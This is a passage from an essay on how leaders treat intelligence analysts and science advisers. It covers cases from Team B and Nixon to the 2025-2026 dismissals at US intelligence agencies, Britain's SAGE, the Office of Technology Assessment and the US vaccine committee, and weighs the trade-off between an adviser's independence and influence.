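The Defense Department's inspector general concluded in 2007 that this work had been legal but inappropriate, because the briefing did not clearly show how far it departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith maintained that his staff had only criticised intelligence, as policymakers are entitled to do, and had not produced any. But Tenet could not answer a slide that nobody had shown him. The CIA had been able to answer Team B because the two sides met and argued over the evidence. A leader who wanted the right answer would have had good reason to invite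 both sides.

### Dismissals and lost clearances

Nixon dismissed Helms after winning re-election in 1972. James Schlesinger, who took over in February 1973, removed more than a thousand CIA employees in about five months. Colby then dissolved the Office of National Estimates, which Sherman Kent had once run (Roman, 2026, *Intelligence Analysis and the CIA*). Colby himself thought the office had become too remote from its readers, and he replaced it with individual experts on each region or subject.

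Replacing a chief causes a president more trouble than ignoring one. The dismissal makes news, the Senate has to confirm a successor, and the successor may be no more obedient. Colby, Nixon's choice, told congressional investigators far more about the CIA's past misdeeds than Ford's White House wanted, and Ford dismissed him in November 1975. A dismissed chief can also speak out, although he can no longer brief anyone.

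Leaders can go further and weaken protections for the whole workforce. An analyst who loses a security clearance can no longer do the job, or similar work for a contractor. Retired officials often need clearances too, so leaders can also threaten people they cannot dismiss. Curlee explains that officials who think they lost a clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing can appeal to an advisory panel, but that the head of the agency can ignore its findings.

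A leader who punishes advisers for their warnings can no longer infer much from their silence. Suppose that 20 situations in every 100 are dangerous and that analysts recognise all of them. If they always warn her, silence means that she is safe. If fear suppresses half the warnings, they stay silent in 90 cases, 10 of which are dangerous, so the risk when they are silent is about 11%. If fear suppresses four fifths of the warnings, the risk is about 17%, only slightly below the 20% she could have assumed without analysts.

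### 2025: from Venezuela to Iran

Days after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Curlee, then a National Security Council official, sent the request. She writes that the question came from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser, and closely matched the wording of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which Trump invoked that March to deport Venezuelans.

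The council found that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang. Officials then told it to reconsider and rewrite its assessment, according to Taipei Times (2025). The version dated 7 April reached the same conclusion, although FBI analysts believed that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. IBTimes reported that the text became public in May through a freedom of information request.

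On 13 May Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed Mike Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had more than 25 years' experience, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025). Gabbard's office said they opposed Trump but gave no examples, according to a fuller version of the story in Lakeland Today's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*. The next day Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told Gabbard in his *Letter from Ranking Member Himes to DNI Regarding NIC* (2025) that so serious an allegation against career officers required evidence.

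Gabbard also ordered the council to move from the CIA's premises to those of her own office. The move put it closer to her but further from the agency that wrote most of its drafts.

Gabbard's own standing with Trump came into question over Iran. In March she had told Congress that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. When a reporter reminded Trump of this on 17 June, he dismissed her testimony and said Iran was very close to having one. Three days later he said she was wrong. Gabbard then accused the media of taking her words out of context and said Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months. American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites that weekend.

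An early report from the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the bombing had set Iran back by only a few months, though Trump had said that it obliterated the sites. On 22 August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon gave no detailed reason. Curlee attributes the removal to the damage assessment. This is plausible, given how angrily the administration had attacked the assessment, but it remains an inference.

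That month Gabbard also revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. During 2025 she cut her office's staff by about 40%, and the CIA offered its entire workforce eight months of pay and benefits to resign, according to Just Security. Cuts that large remove people of every opinion, so they are weaker evidence of retaliation than the dismissals of Collins and his deputy.

### 2026: three directors and a survey

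John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, then ordered his agency to retract or revise 19 old reports that the president's outside advisory board had flagged for bias. The same board, under a slightly longer name, had proposed Team B. The agency published redacted versions of three of the reports, and several former officials who read them questioned the grounds for its decision, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*.

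Gabbard resigned in June 2026, as her husband was being treated for cancer. Politicians in both parties objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting director. Lawfare reported that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said the country did not need a "weaponized" intelligence director. Trump nominated Jay Clayton for the permanent post on 12 June, but senators' plans for a hearing collapsed five days later, leaving Pulte to take over that Friday (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes voter-restriction bill*, 2026). Within a week Pulte had removed roughly 50 career and political staff (DiMolfetta, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, 2026).

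Significantly more CIA employees have said since Trump's return that political influence is undermining objective analysis, according to an annual survey by the agency's ombudsman for analytic integrity that *The Atlantic* described on 10 July. They objected to Gabbard's removal of clearances and to a climate in which the president misrepresented intelligence in public, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026). Some felt pressured to reach particular conclusions.

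The survey is useful evidence of alarm, but it does not measure how much analysis had changed, since analysts can fear for the agency's objectivity without having altered their own work. It was voluntary, the agency has not published it, and *The Atlantic*'s reporter could not establish how many people replied, according to passages quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). Worried employees may have been more likely to respond, but some of the most worried may already have left. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger, or whether "significantly" meant a rise of five percentage points or fifty.

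Six days later Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the agencies had jointly concluded that China did not try to affect the result. A White House task force had searched the archives and released documents to support the claim. Curlee points to one of them, a three-page CIA note with no date, serial number or authoring office. The task force went back to raw reports to bypass a finished judgement, as Feith's staff had in 2002, but it presented its material to the public.

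Clayton took office in August and began to undo his predecessors' work. He disbanded a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reports that he also stopped a plan to replace the office of the official who oversees the president's daily brief with a private dining room.

By November the damage to the council was clearer. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA had stopped co-writing the council's assessments the year before, amid a feud with Gabbard's office. The council's work slowed, and five current and former officials said none of its assessments had focused on the war with Iran. Gabbard's office had also briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress after the strikes of June 2025 and again after the capture of Nicolás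 Maduro in January 2026, having accused lawmakers of leaking.

Two former officials and a serving one told the reporters that some analysts avoided contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation, but did not say on which subjects. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the council's work, and the director's office said the number of assessments was close to its historic trend. An intelligence official said in an updated version, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, that the CIA had begun co-writing some assessments again in recent months.

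The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. A week later Himes, who will chair the House committee from January 2027, announced plans to investigate retaliatory dismissals and self-censorship. He said that a separate, legally required survey showed the workforce had begun to feel "very real political pressure" in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026). Himes has seen the results, unlike most people, but he has a political interest in how they are presented. His inquiry could resolve some of the uncertainty if it obtains drafts and editing records as well as testimony.

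### The administration's case

Trump's officials deny politicizing intelligence and say they are cleaning it up. Ratcliffe told a Cabinet meeting that he was restructuring the CIA to remove politicization by "bad actors in the past". They have some evidence of past politicization. In October 2020, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter saying that emails from the laptop of Joe Biden's son looked like a Russian operation. The signatories admitted that they had no proof, and journalists later authenticated many of the emails. Trump revoked the signatories' security clearances on his first day back in office.

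The letter came from retired officials, but there is also a complaint about serving analysts. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, the ombudsman for the intelligence agencies' analysis, told the Senate that some China analysts had been reluctant to put their work forward. They disagreed with Trump's policies and did not want to support them, which is politicization too. (He also recorded complaints that managers had held up work on Russia because it was unwelcome.)

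Curlee says the Trump administration dismissed her for being transgender, but she concedes that Ratcliffe's review found real faults in a 2016 assessment that Russia had tried to help Trump win. Its writers worked too fast, shared the evidence with too few colleagues and included a dossier of unverified allegations over senior analysts' objections. But she points out that a bipartisan Senate committee, whose members included Marco Rubio, later secretary of state, had upheld the assessment. In her view, an honest review did not require a criminal referral of the former CIA director or the loss of people's livelihoods.

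The administration's constitutional argument is harder to dismiss. Voters elect the president, who is responsible for the decisions and has to be able to trust the people who inform him. An agency whose leaders nobody could remove might pursue its own policy. The law also lets a director dismiss the council's leaders without proving bias. But the right to choose advisers does not make the new ones more accurate, or entitle a leader to present an answer he chose to a court or the public as the agencies' independent judgement.

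Betts offered a less partisan explanation in August 2025. Both parties agree in principle that analysts should keep political opinions out of their assessments, but polarisation has made it hard for the parties to agree even on the facts, and each accuses the other of bad faith. A reader who already distrusts the agencies will therefore take an unwelcome finding as proof of bias. Barrett, in *Retired intelligence leaders versus President Trump*, puts more of the blame on Trump and regards the hostility of some intelligence officers as a response to the president's antagonism and indifference.

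The charge of bias could be tested by comparing the agencies' errors under presidents of both parties and checking whether the errors consistently favoured one side. Gabbard's office made no such comparison before dismissing Collins. It made a claim about two people's loyalties a week after their unwelcome memo became public, and it cited no passage that those loyalties had distorted.

### What cost the analysts their influence

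The White House chose the question the council answered, so the council had not strayed from its reader's concerns. The council's leaders had no job security, but they controlled their conclusion and used that control to contradict a legal argument the administration needed. The episode fits Rovner's theory that leaders press for agreement when they have committed themselves in public. It is poor evidence that independence makes an adviser irrelevant, because officials were unlikely to demand a rewrite of a paper that did not matter.

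Gabbard's experience supports the same conclusion. She was a political ally whom Trump could dismiss at any time, yet in June 2025 he disregarded her when she repeated the agencies' view of Iran. In July she released documents accusing Obama's officials of manufacturing the Russia findings, and Trump praised her lavishly. Her message had changed since June, but not her post or legal protection. His approval did not bring her much influence, since she was still outside the planning for the Maduro operation six months later. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law described her as marginalised. When Pulte succeeded her, Just Security suggested that her old office might now be serving a political purpose rather than competing to advise the president.

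Ratcliffe is the best example of an adviser who stayed close and did well, because he kept his post and his access to Trump. His analysts did less well, since he withdrew their agency's older work and, by the ombudsman's account, more of them worried about political influence. Nobody has shown that Ratcliffe's access led Trump to change a decision because of the analysts' findings.

Closeness to a leader can help an adviser's career. Curlee recalls briefing a general in Baghdad in March 2005. He sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the rest for his call with the president. She did, and went on to brief a vice president. Twenty years later, Collins held to his conclusion and lost his job. Curlee's compliance served her better than it served the president, who was about to hear a report that left out the bad news.

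Unwelcome advice only partly explains why leaders turn against advisers, since Nixon distrusted the CIA before he had read its briefs. Trump's suspicion also goes back years, but it grew largely out of a finding he disliked, so distrust and dislike of the content are hard to separate in his case.

It is unclear how much this has harmed Trump himself. Curlee argues that the White House seemed unprepared for Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz, and for Iran's government to survive the supreme leader's death, because it had shut out or punished its analysts. But if Trump did receive the reported warnings before he joined the war, the analysts' fear does not explain why he didn't heed them. Other harm would take longer to appear. *An attack on US intelligence*, in Engelsberg Ideas, warns that allied services may share less if they think politics is distorting American intelligence. Experienced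 officers who want to return also face a new background investigation and a polygraph.

No adviser in this episode had secure protection, so it can't be used to measure how much influence advisers lose by being protected. Clayton's arrival provides a partial comparison, because the director changed while the president and the law stayed the same. Briefings to Congress on election threats resumed, and the CIA went back to writing with the council. At least some of the damage therefore came from the feud between Gabbard's office and the CIA, which a new director could ease without new protection for analysts. It is not yet known whether the president now takes more notice of what the analysts write.

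## What happened to protected science advisers

Science advisers usually have more protection than the intelligence officials whom the Trump administration dismissed in 2025 and 2026. Most are professors or doctors who advise a government part-time, so losing the appointment doesn't end their careers. They can often repeat their advice in public, because much of the evidence behind it is already in journals. A leader who suspects bias can also ask scientists outside government to check the advice.

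A professor with a secure job has less reason to flatter a minister, and a minister who distrusts her can get a second opinion on her figures. Both should ease the trade-off between independence and influence, but an adviser with a public audience can embarrass a leader, who may then decide to do without her. A leader who dislikes one expert's advice can also usually find another expert. In *The Politicization of Intelligence, Part 2*, Pielke (2025) recalls that Daniel Sarewitz, another scholar of science policy, wrote of an "excess of objectivity" in arguments over climate change. There is so much climate research that people with opposing values can each find respectable facts to support their side. President Ford's administration had to open secret files to Team B before the panel could dispute the CIA's estimates, whereas a health minister only has to invite a dissenting professor to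 a meeting.

### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and seven colleagues tried to explain why officials use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They compared more and less effective efforts to put science to use, drawing on a Harvard-based research programme's case studies of seasonal climate forecasts, water management, cross-border air pollution and other subjects. They concluded that advice is more likely to have an effect when people see it as relevant, credible and legitimate. Relevant advice bears on a decision they face. Credible advice rests on evidence and reasoning that meet scientific standards. Legitimate advice comes from people who were unbiased and dealt fairly with those who have other values and interests.

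Raising one of these qualities often lowers another. Suppose a water board wants to know how much farmers can safely pump from an aquifer. If the board's officials help design the study, it will probably answer their question, but the farmers may suspect that the board wanted an excuse to cut their quotas. If hydrologists work alone, other hydrologists will trust the result, but it may arrive after the board has set the quotas. If farmers join the panel, they may accept its findings more easily, but outside scientists may wonder whether the members bargained over the numbers. Cash and colleagues found that in the more effective efforts, people kept working to communicate between the two sides, translate technical language and mediate disputes.

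In his argument about intelligence, Sherman Kent focused mostly on relevance and credibility. Legitimacy matters more in science advice than in intelligence because many people besides the leader can see the advice and object to it.

The paper's weakness is that all three qualities are perceptions, and the researchers studied them mostly after officials had decided whether to act on the reports. An official who has acted on a report will tend to call it credible, and one who has rejected it has a reason to call it biased. The perceptions may therefore be partly a result of influence rather than its cause.

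### Nixon's scientists

President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its members were mostly academics who served part-time under the president's full-time science adviser. They had access to the White House and jobs to go back to, but the president could dismiss them at any time.

Disputes over two projects turned Richard Nixon against the presidential science advisers. One was the missile defence he promoted in 1969, which Jerome Wiesner and George Kistiakowsky publicly opposed. Both had chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee under earlier presidents. The other was a government-funded supersonic airliner. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist then on the committee, led a White House review of the aircraft in 1969. His panel advised against it, and the White House kept the report secret. When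 Congress asked Garwin to testify in 1970, he argued against the aircraft from public information without disclosing the panel's findings. Congress ended the aircraft's funding in March 1971.

After his re-election, Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and did not replace them. In January 1973 he announced that he would also abolish the White House science office. The head of the National Science Foundation, which was outside the White House, took on the job of science adviser.

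Garwin's private advice had no apparent effect on Nixon. His public criticism may have had some effect on Congress, although members were also worried about the aircraft's cost and noise. By going public, he gained Congress as an audience but lost Nixon, and his colleagues lost their advisory seats along with him. In Malis's model, the threat of public criticism is useful to advisers. Once these advisers had carried it out, the threat lost its force, and Nixon had little reason to keep talking to them in private.

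The testimony was one of several causes. Nixon was also trying to shrink the president's staff, and Henry Kissinger's office had taken over much of the defence advice that had once made the committee important. Many academic scientists opposed the Vietnam War, and Nixon distrusted universities in any case. Congress restored a White House science office by law in 1976, but a new council of outside scientists did not begin until 1990.

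### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get scientific advice that did not come from the president. Six senators and six representatives oversaw the office, with equal numbers from each party. Congressional committees requested the studies. For each study, the staff convened a panel of experts and people with a stake in the issue, and the report usually set out several policy options without recommending one.

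In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Pielke distinguishes two ways of giving this kind of advice. An advocate narrows the choice, like someone who tells a hungry visitor to eat at a particular restaurant. An honest broker widens or clarifies it, like someone who hands the visitor a guide to all the restaurants in town. Pielke considers both roles respectable, but he objects to experts who present their preferred policy as the only one consistent with the science. Garwin was openly an advocate when he testified, while the office tried to be an honest broker.

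The office was also an example of what David Guston, one of Cash's co-authors, called a boundary organisation. In a 2001 article, he described such organisations as working between science and politics, involving people from both sides and answering to each separately. A boundary organisation has a reason not to favour either side too much because it needs both. Scientists can stop taking part if officials start dictating results, and officials can withdraw their money or attention if the work becomes useless to them.

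Guston's idea explains how the office stayed balanced better than how it ended. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. The office cost about $22 million a year, around 1% of that spending. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, won a House vote to save it, but the final budget provided only enough money to close it. It closed in September 1995, though Congress never repealed the law that created it.

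Some conservatives thought the office leaned left. In 1984 it infuriated supporters of President Reagan's missile defence programme by publishing a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, argued that a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. But the office survived for another eleven years, so the paper cannot be the main reason it closed. The new majority was also cutting committee staff by a third and the budget of Congress's auditors by a quarter, which suggests that money and symbolism mattered a good deal.

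The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), argued that the office had adopted neutrality as a strategy for surviving while it served politicians who disagreed. The strategy worked for two decades, but neither party could make much use of a neutral adviser against the other, and few members were prepared to fight for the office. Its balanced board stopped either party from steering it but could not make the majority want it. Its studies also often took more than a year, so some arrived too late for the bill that had prompted them. In Cash's terms, its reports were widely credible but not always relevant.

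### SAGE and Independent SAGE

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had a much more attentive audience. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, most of them unpaid. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the retired judge Hallett (2025) found that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure.

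The two chairs, Patrick Vallance and Christopher Whitty, handled all contact with ministers and took care not to tell the other scientists what ministers had said. This kept political pressure away from the science, as Kent would have wished, but it also left the scientists without guidance. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural subgroup, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Members did not know what the government was trying to achieve or which measures it had ruled out. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said they had spent too little time on lockdowns in early March 2020 because they were unsure whether such drastic measures were politically acceptable.

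Despite their distance from ministers, these scientists therefore still limited their work to what they imagined ministers would accept. The distance meant they had to guess what that was, like the employee in Prendergast's model who cannot see his boss's opinion. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, modelling suggests that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, though slow modelling was only one of several reasons for the delay in locking down.

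Hallett also describes a dispute about how many views a leader should hear. SAGE's minutes gave a consensus and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on one of its subgroups, thought this offered ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up relying on one person. His reply is a practical objection to Pielke's honest broker, since a range of options is little use to a leader who can't judge between them. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, struggled with the science, and Vallance wrote in his diary that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled" in a meeting about schools. Hallett sided with consensus, but she wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and to set out the options.

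Ministers did not always follow SAGE's advice, despite its access to them. In March 2020 all four UK governments followed clear advice to lock down, but did so late. On 4 July the government lifted most restrictions in England despite advice that this was risky. The August scheme that subsidised restaurant meals was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice", according to the inquiry's report, as quoted by the BBC. On 20 September Johnson heard from scientists who disagreed with the mainstream view. Ministers then chose weak restrictions that autumn despite warnings.

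The Treasury was closer to ministers than SAGE was, and its advice was worse. A Treasury paper prepared for the chancellor that September described a short lockdown as "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one. By October Johnson was asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". SAGE was by then publishing its papers, so outsiders could have spotted a similar gap in them, but they could not check the Treasury's work because the government kept its economic advice private.

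Ministers also used their closeness to SAGE to shield themselves. They or their colleagues claimed to be "following the science", or something similar, at 15 of 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, often with the scientists standing next to them. Yet the government had published little of the science. Vallance later admitted that the phrase blurred the line between advice and policy. People who hated the policy blamed the advisers, and Whitty needed police protection for nine months. Hallett thinks the phrase may have contributed to the abuse of advisers.

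The secrecy prompted David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, to found a rival group, Independent SAGE, which chose its own members and had no official role. It held its first public meeting on 4 May 2020, then broadcast regular briefings and pressed for tougher action. It was a prominent critic, but it is hard to identify a decision that ministers changed because of it. It may have hastened the release of SAGE's papers, although Vallance had already begun releasing them, with the first batch published on 20 March.

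The psychologist Susan Michie took part in both groups. She partly blames the relationship between scientists and policymakers for Britain's poor performance despite good advice. In its response to the inquiry, the UK Government likewise listed a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy.

Scotland tried to bring advisers and ministers closer. Nicola Sturgeon, the first minister, could not question SAGE's scientists directly, so she had her own advisory group set up. It could offer advice without being asked, and did so eight times. The chief medical officer was supposed to carry its views to ministers, but he was so busy that he attended only 8 of its 40 meetings in 2020. Although his deputies often went instead, members complained that they heard little about what happened to their advice.

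### The American vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices dates from 1964 and advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. It reviews evidence and votes in public. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) explains that the committee's recommendations affect insurance coverage once the CDC adopts them. Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines a federal programme for children covers. A health secretary who disagrees with the committee therefore can't simply ignore it, the way Nixon left the CIA's reports unread.

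In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. Kennedy, a longstanding opponent of many vaccines, said the members had persistent conflicts of interest and approved almost any vaccine put before them, and that only removing them all would restore public trust. He also said that the Biden administration had appointed all of them, and that without removals President Trump could not choose a majority until 2028.

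The first complaint, about conflicts of interest, was largely out of date. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of members declaring conflicts had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The second reason is more candid, because a secretary who wants his own majority wants to change the outcome of votes.

The new panel Kennedy appointed voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on COVID-19 shots. Then, on 5 January 2026, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. Techdirt, a site hostile to Kennedy, saw no sign that the panel had asked for this cut. If it hadn't, Kennedy bypassed even the advisers he had picked.

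The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, federal judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring such committees to be balanced, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of them from serving, set aside the committee's votes and suspended the new childhood schedule. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the administration appealed only the block on the appointees. In June, the medical groups complained that the health department had stalled its own appeal for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

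At a hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer argued that the order had paralysed the committee, because a court might block any new member too. The appeal judges also had doubts about the order. Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to bar the appointees. By then the committee had cancelled two meetings, and a third, due later that month, looked likely to be cancelled too.

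The law protected the committee's balance without restoring its advice. Murphy's order did not put the 17 dismissed members back, and Kennedy's replacements could not serve. In June the department had also issued a charter that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines. It is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, which doctors can follow, but the societies cannot decide what the federal programme covers. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called their efforts "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". (The society behind IDSA Reporter is one of the plaintiffs.)

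Rovner's theory about intelligence fits this case well. Kennedy needed the committee's endorsement to change policy through the usual process, so he had a stronger reason to replace its members than to ignore them. The dismissed experts kept their careers, their reputations and much of their audience among doctors, but lost their influence with the only officials who could turn their votes into federal policy.

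### Publishing, campaigning and closeness

Garwin and Vallance both took scientific advice to the public, with different results. Vallance published what SAGE had told ministers, with the Cabinet Office's approval, and stayed in his post until 2023. Garwin spoke against an aircraft that the president was still trying to save. Leaders may tolerate the publication of advice more easily than opposition to their policies. But Johnson also needed scientists beside him to persuade people to stay at home, and Nixon had no similar need for physicists. SAGE had less influence on decisions in the summer and autumn of 2020, after it began publishing, than it had in March. By then infections had fallen and the economic costs of restrictions had grown, so publication was probably not the cause.

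Advisers can lose credibility by being too close to the officials they advise. Kennedy's appointees had his support, but major medical societies would not rely on their recommendations. Northern Ireland had a milder version of this problem. Its chief medical officer, Michael McBride, also helped to manage the health department and run its pandemic response. Hallett doubted that he could advise the other ministers without reflecting his own department's interests, and recommended separating the two jobs.

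SAGE came closest to keeping both independence and influence during a crisis, though its independence left its scientists with poor guidance and its influence was uneven. The vaccine committee had kept both for much longer. For most of its first 60 years, CDC directors usually adopted its recommendations, and occasional disagreements did no lasting harm. In September 2021, then-director Rochelle Walensky overruled it by recommending COVID-19 boosters for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus, and no member lost a seat over it. But she and the committee both wanted to use vaccines to prevent disease and differed only over who needed another dose. The committee's protection was first seriously tested under a secretary who rejected much of its work, and he removed every member within four months of taking office.

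## Arrangements meant to give an adviser both protection and access

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could replace the whole vaccine committee because he both received its advice and controlled who served on it. Governments have tried for decades to separate these roles in intelligence work, so that analysts can talk to officials every day without depending on them for their jobs.

### Briefers and analysts on loan

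A CIA briefer takes the President's Daily Brief to a senior official in the morning, sits with him while he reads it, answers what she can and takes the other questions back to the analysts. The analysts learn what he wants to know, but he doesn't write their performance appraisals or edit their drafts.

In the spring and summer of 2001, President George W. Bush asked his briefers several times whether any of the terrorist threats they were reporting pointed to the United States. The CIA responded with an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which he received on 6 August. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an attack in the United States again before 11 September. The briefers had passed on his question and brought him an answer, but they could not make him act on it.

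Analysts need this contact because the value of a fact depends on the decision it might change. Fischhoff recommends estimating that value before writing anything. In an invented example, a leader is considering sanctions that would gain her 10 points if her allies joined in and cost her 10 if they didn't. She puts the chance of their joining at 60%, so imposing sanctions gains her 2 points on average. If an analyst could tell her in advance what the allies would do, she would impose sanctions only when they would join, for an average gain of 6. The analyst's answer is therefore worth the difference, 4 points. Even a flawless paper on the target country's industries is worth nothing if it couldn't change her choice.

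An analyst who has never heard how the client sees the choice cannot know which paper to write. Fischhoff warns that standard request forms can leave analyst and client believing they understand each other when they don't. He adds that someone who speaks for a busy client may misreport the client's views, which is also a risk with briefers.

An analyst on loan to a policy office works directly with officials, without a go-between, for a year or two, while his own agency remains responsible for his career. According to the CIA, Tom Bjorkman, a CIA officer who spent two years at the State Department, came back convinced that continual contact with officials was beneficial. He also found that cabinet-level officials needed different support than did the senior staff who shaped their choices.

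While on the National Security Council staff, Robert Blackwill, a former ambassador, arranged direct help from CIA analysts because the standard reports were irrelevant to his work. Lamanna (2011), in *Theoretical Reasons for Variations in the Intelligence-Policymaking Distance*, quotes his view that close relationships "encouraged frankness—not politicization". But as the client, Blackwill could not know what his analysts had decided not to tell him.

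Placing an analyst in a policy office on loan from another agency protects his job better than it protects his place in that office. Much of the Director of National Intelligence's staff is on loan from the CIA and other agencies. When Bill Pulte cut that staff in 2026, he fired some people but sent a larger number back to their home agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The officers he sent back were still employed, but they no longer advised the director's office.

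### Written standards and an ombudsman

Briefers and analysts on loan depend on managers at home to resist pressure on their behalf. Congress tried to give those managers some legal support in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Zulauf (2021), in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, picks out three sections:

- Section 1017 requires the director to ensure that agencies analyse alternatives to their main conclusion.
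- Section 1019 makes the director responsible for ensuring that finished analysis is objective and independent, as the law had required since 1992, and that it follows proper methods.
- Section 1020 gives analysts in the director's office someone who can counsel them, arbitrate, and inquire into complaints of politicization.

The director's office put these standards into Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it issued in 2007 and rewrote in 2015. The rewritten directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), makes both sides of Kent's bargain mandatory. Analysts must not shape an assessment for a particular audience or policy, but they must keep up with their customers' activities and schedules and write about matters that affect opportunities for action.

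The directive's technical rules probably give more protection than its general principles. Analysts who call an event "likely" must mean a chance of 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. They must also explain whether a major judgement has changed since the last paper. If analysts have called a war very likely, a manager who fears the minister's temper and wants to soften this to "likely" must now put the odds below 80% and explain what has changed. Before, she could have just altered the word. Analysts also have less need to please people if they can earn promotion through sound method. Congress has ordered heads of analysis to report how compliance counts towards appraisals, pay and promotion, according to Counsel Stack's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence*.

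Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, consider the improvement modest. They write that the directive made different agencies' papers easier to compare, but that its main ideas differ little from what Kent published in 1949. Zulauf was more positive, reporting that surveys and evaluations showed politicization to be rare. But those evaluations would miss much soft politicization, because a reviewer who sees only the finished paper cannot tell what its writer decided to leave out.

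Zulauf was the ombudsman for the intelligence agencies' analysis from 2018 to 2021. His last big case began in late 2020, when analysts complained that officials were distorting their work on Russian and Chinese interference in the election. The analysts first went to their managers, almost all without success, and then to their own agencies' ombudsmen, three of whom took the matter to Zulauf. He and his deputy interviewed analysts and leaders, compared officials' public statements with the written record, and traced the problem to the leaders of the office he worked for. Zulauf brought a signed resignation letter when he went to tell John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had broken the law. He didn't need the letter, because Ratcliffe sent the report out unchanged.

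An ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations but cannot restore deleted text. The report went to the Senate on 6 January 2021, two months after the election and two weeks before the administration left office. By then it could do little for the readers of the distorted analysis.

He is vulnerable too. The directive requires him to operate independently and bars him from holding any other position in the director's office, but he reports to the deputy director for mission integration. Curlee and Feinberg point out that he therefore answers to the same leadership that would apply any pressure. In one of his first acts as acting director, Pulte dismissed the head of mission integration. Pulte also removed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council.

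### Dissents and devil's advocates

An agency that loses an argument over an American intelligence estimate can have its disagreement printed in the document. This preserves the judgement, even if the person who made it has no protection. The State Department's intelligence bureau used this right in 1969 to restore the judgement on Soviet aims that Richard Helms had deleted.

The practice grew out of frustration with requiring unanimity. During the Second World War the United States copied Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, whose members all had to agree. Lamanna recounts that serious disputes in the American version ended only when one side backed down or somebody found wording vague enough for both to accept. The American committee's staff therefore proposed a chairman answerable to the president, who would decide the final text while departments recorded their dissents. In January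 1946 President Truman set up the CIA's predecessor roughly along those lines.

A dissent is useful only if someone reads it. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors later found no such programme. White House officials said in July 2003 that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole document. Directive 203 now requires analysts to bring significant differences between agencies to their customers' attention.

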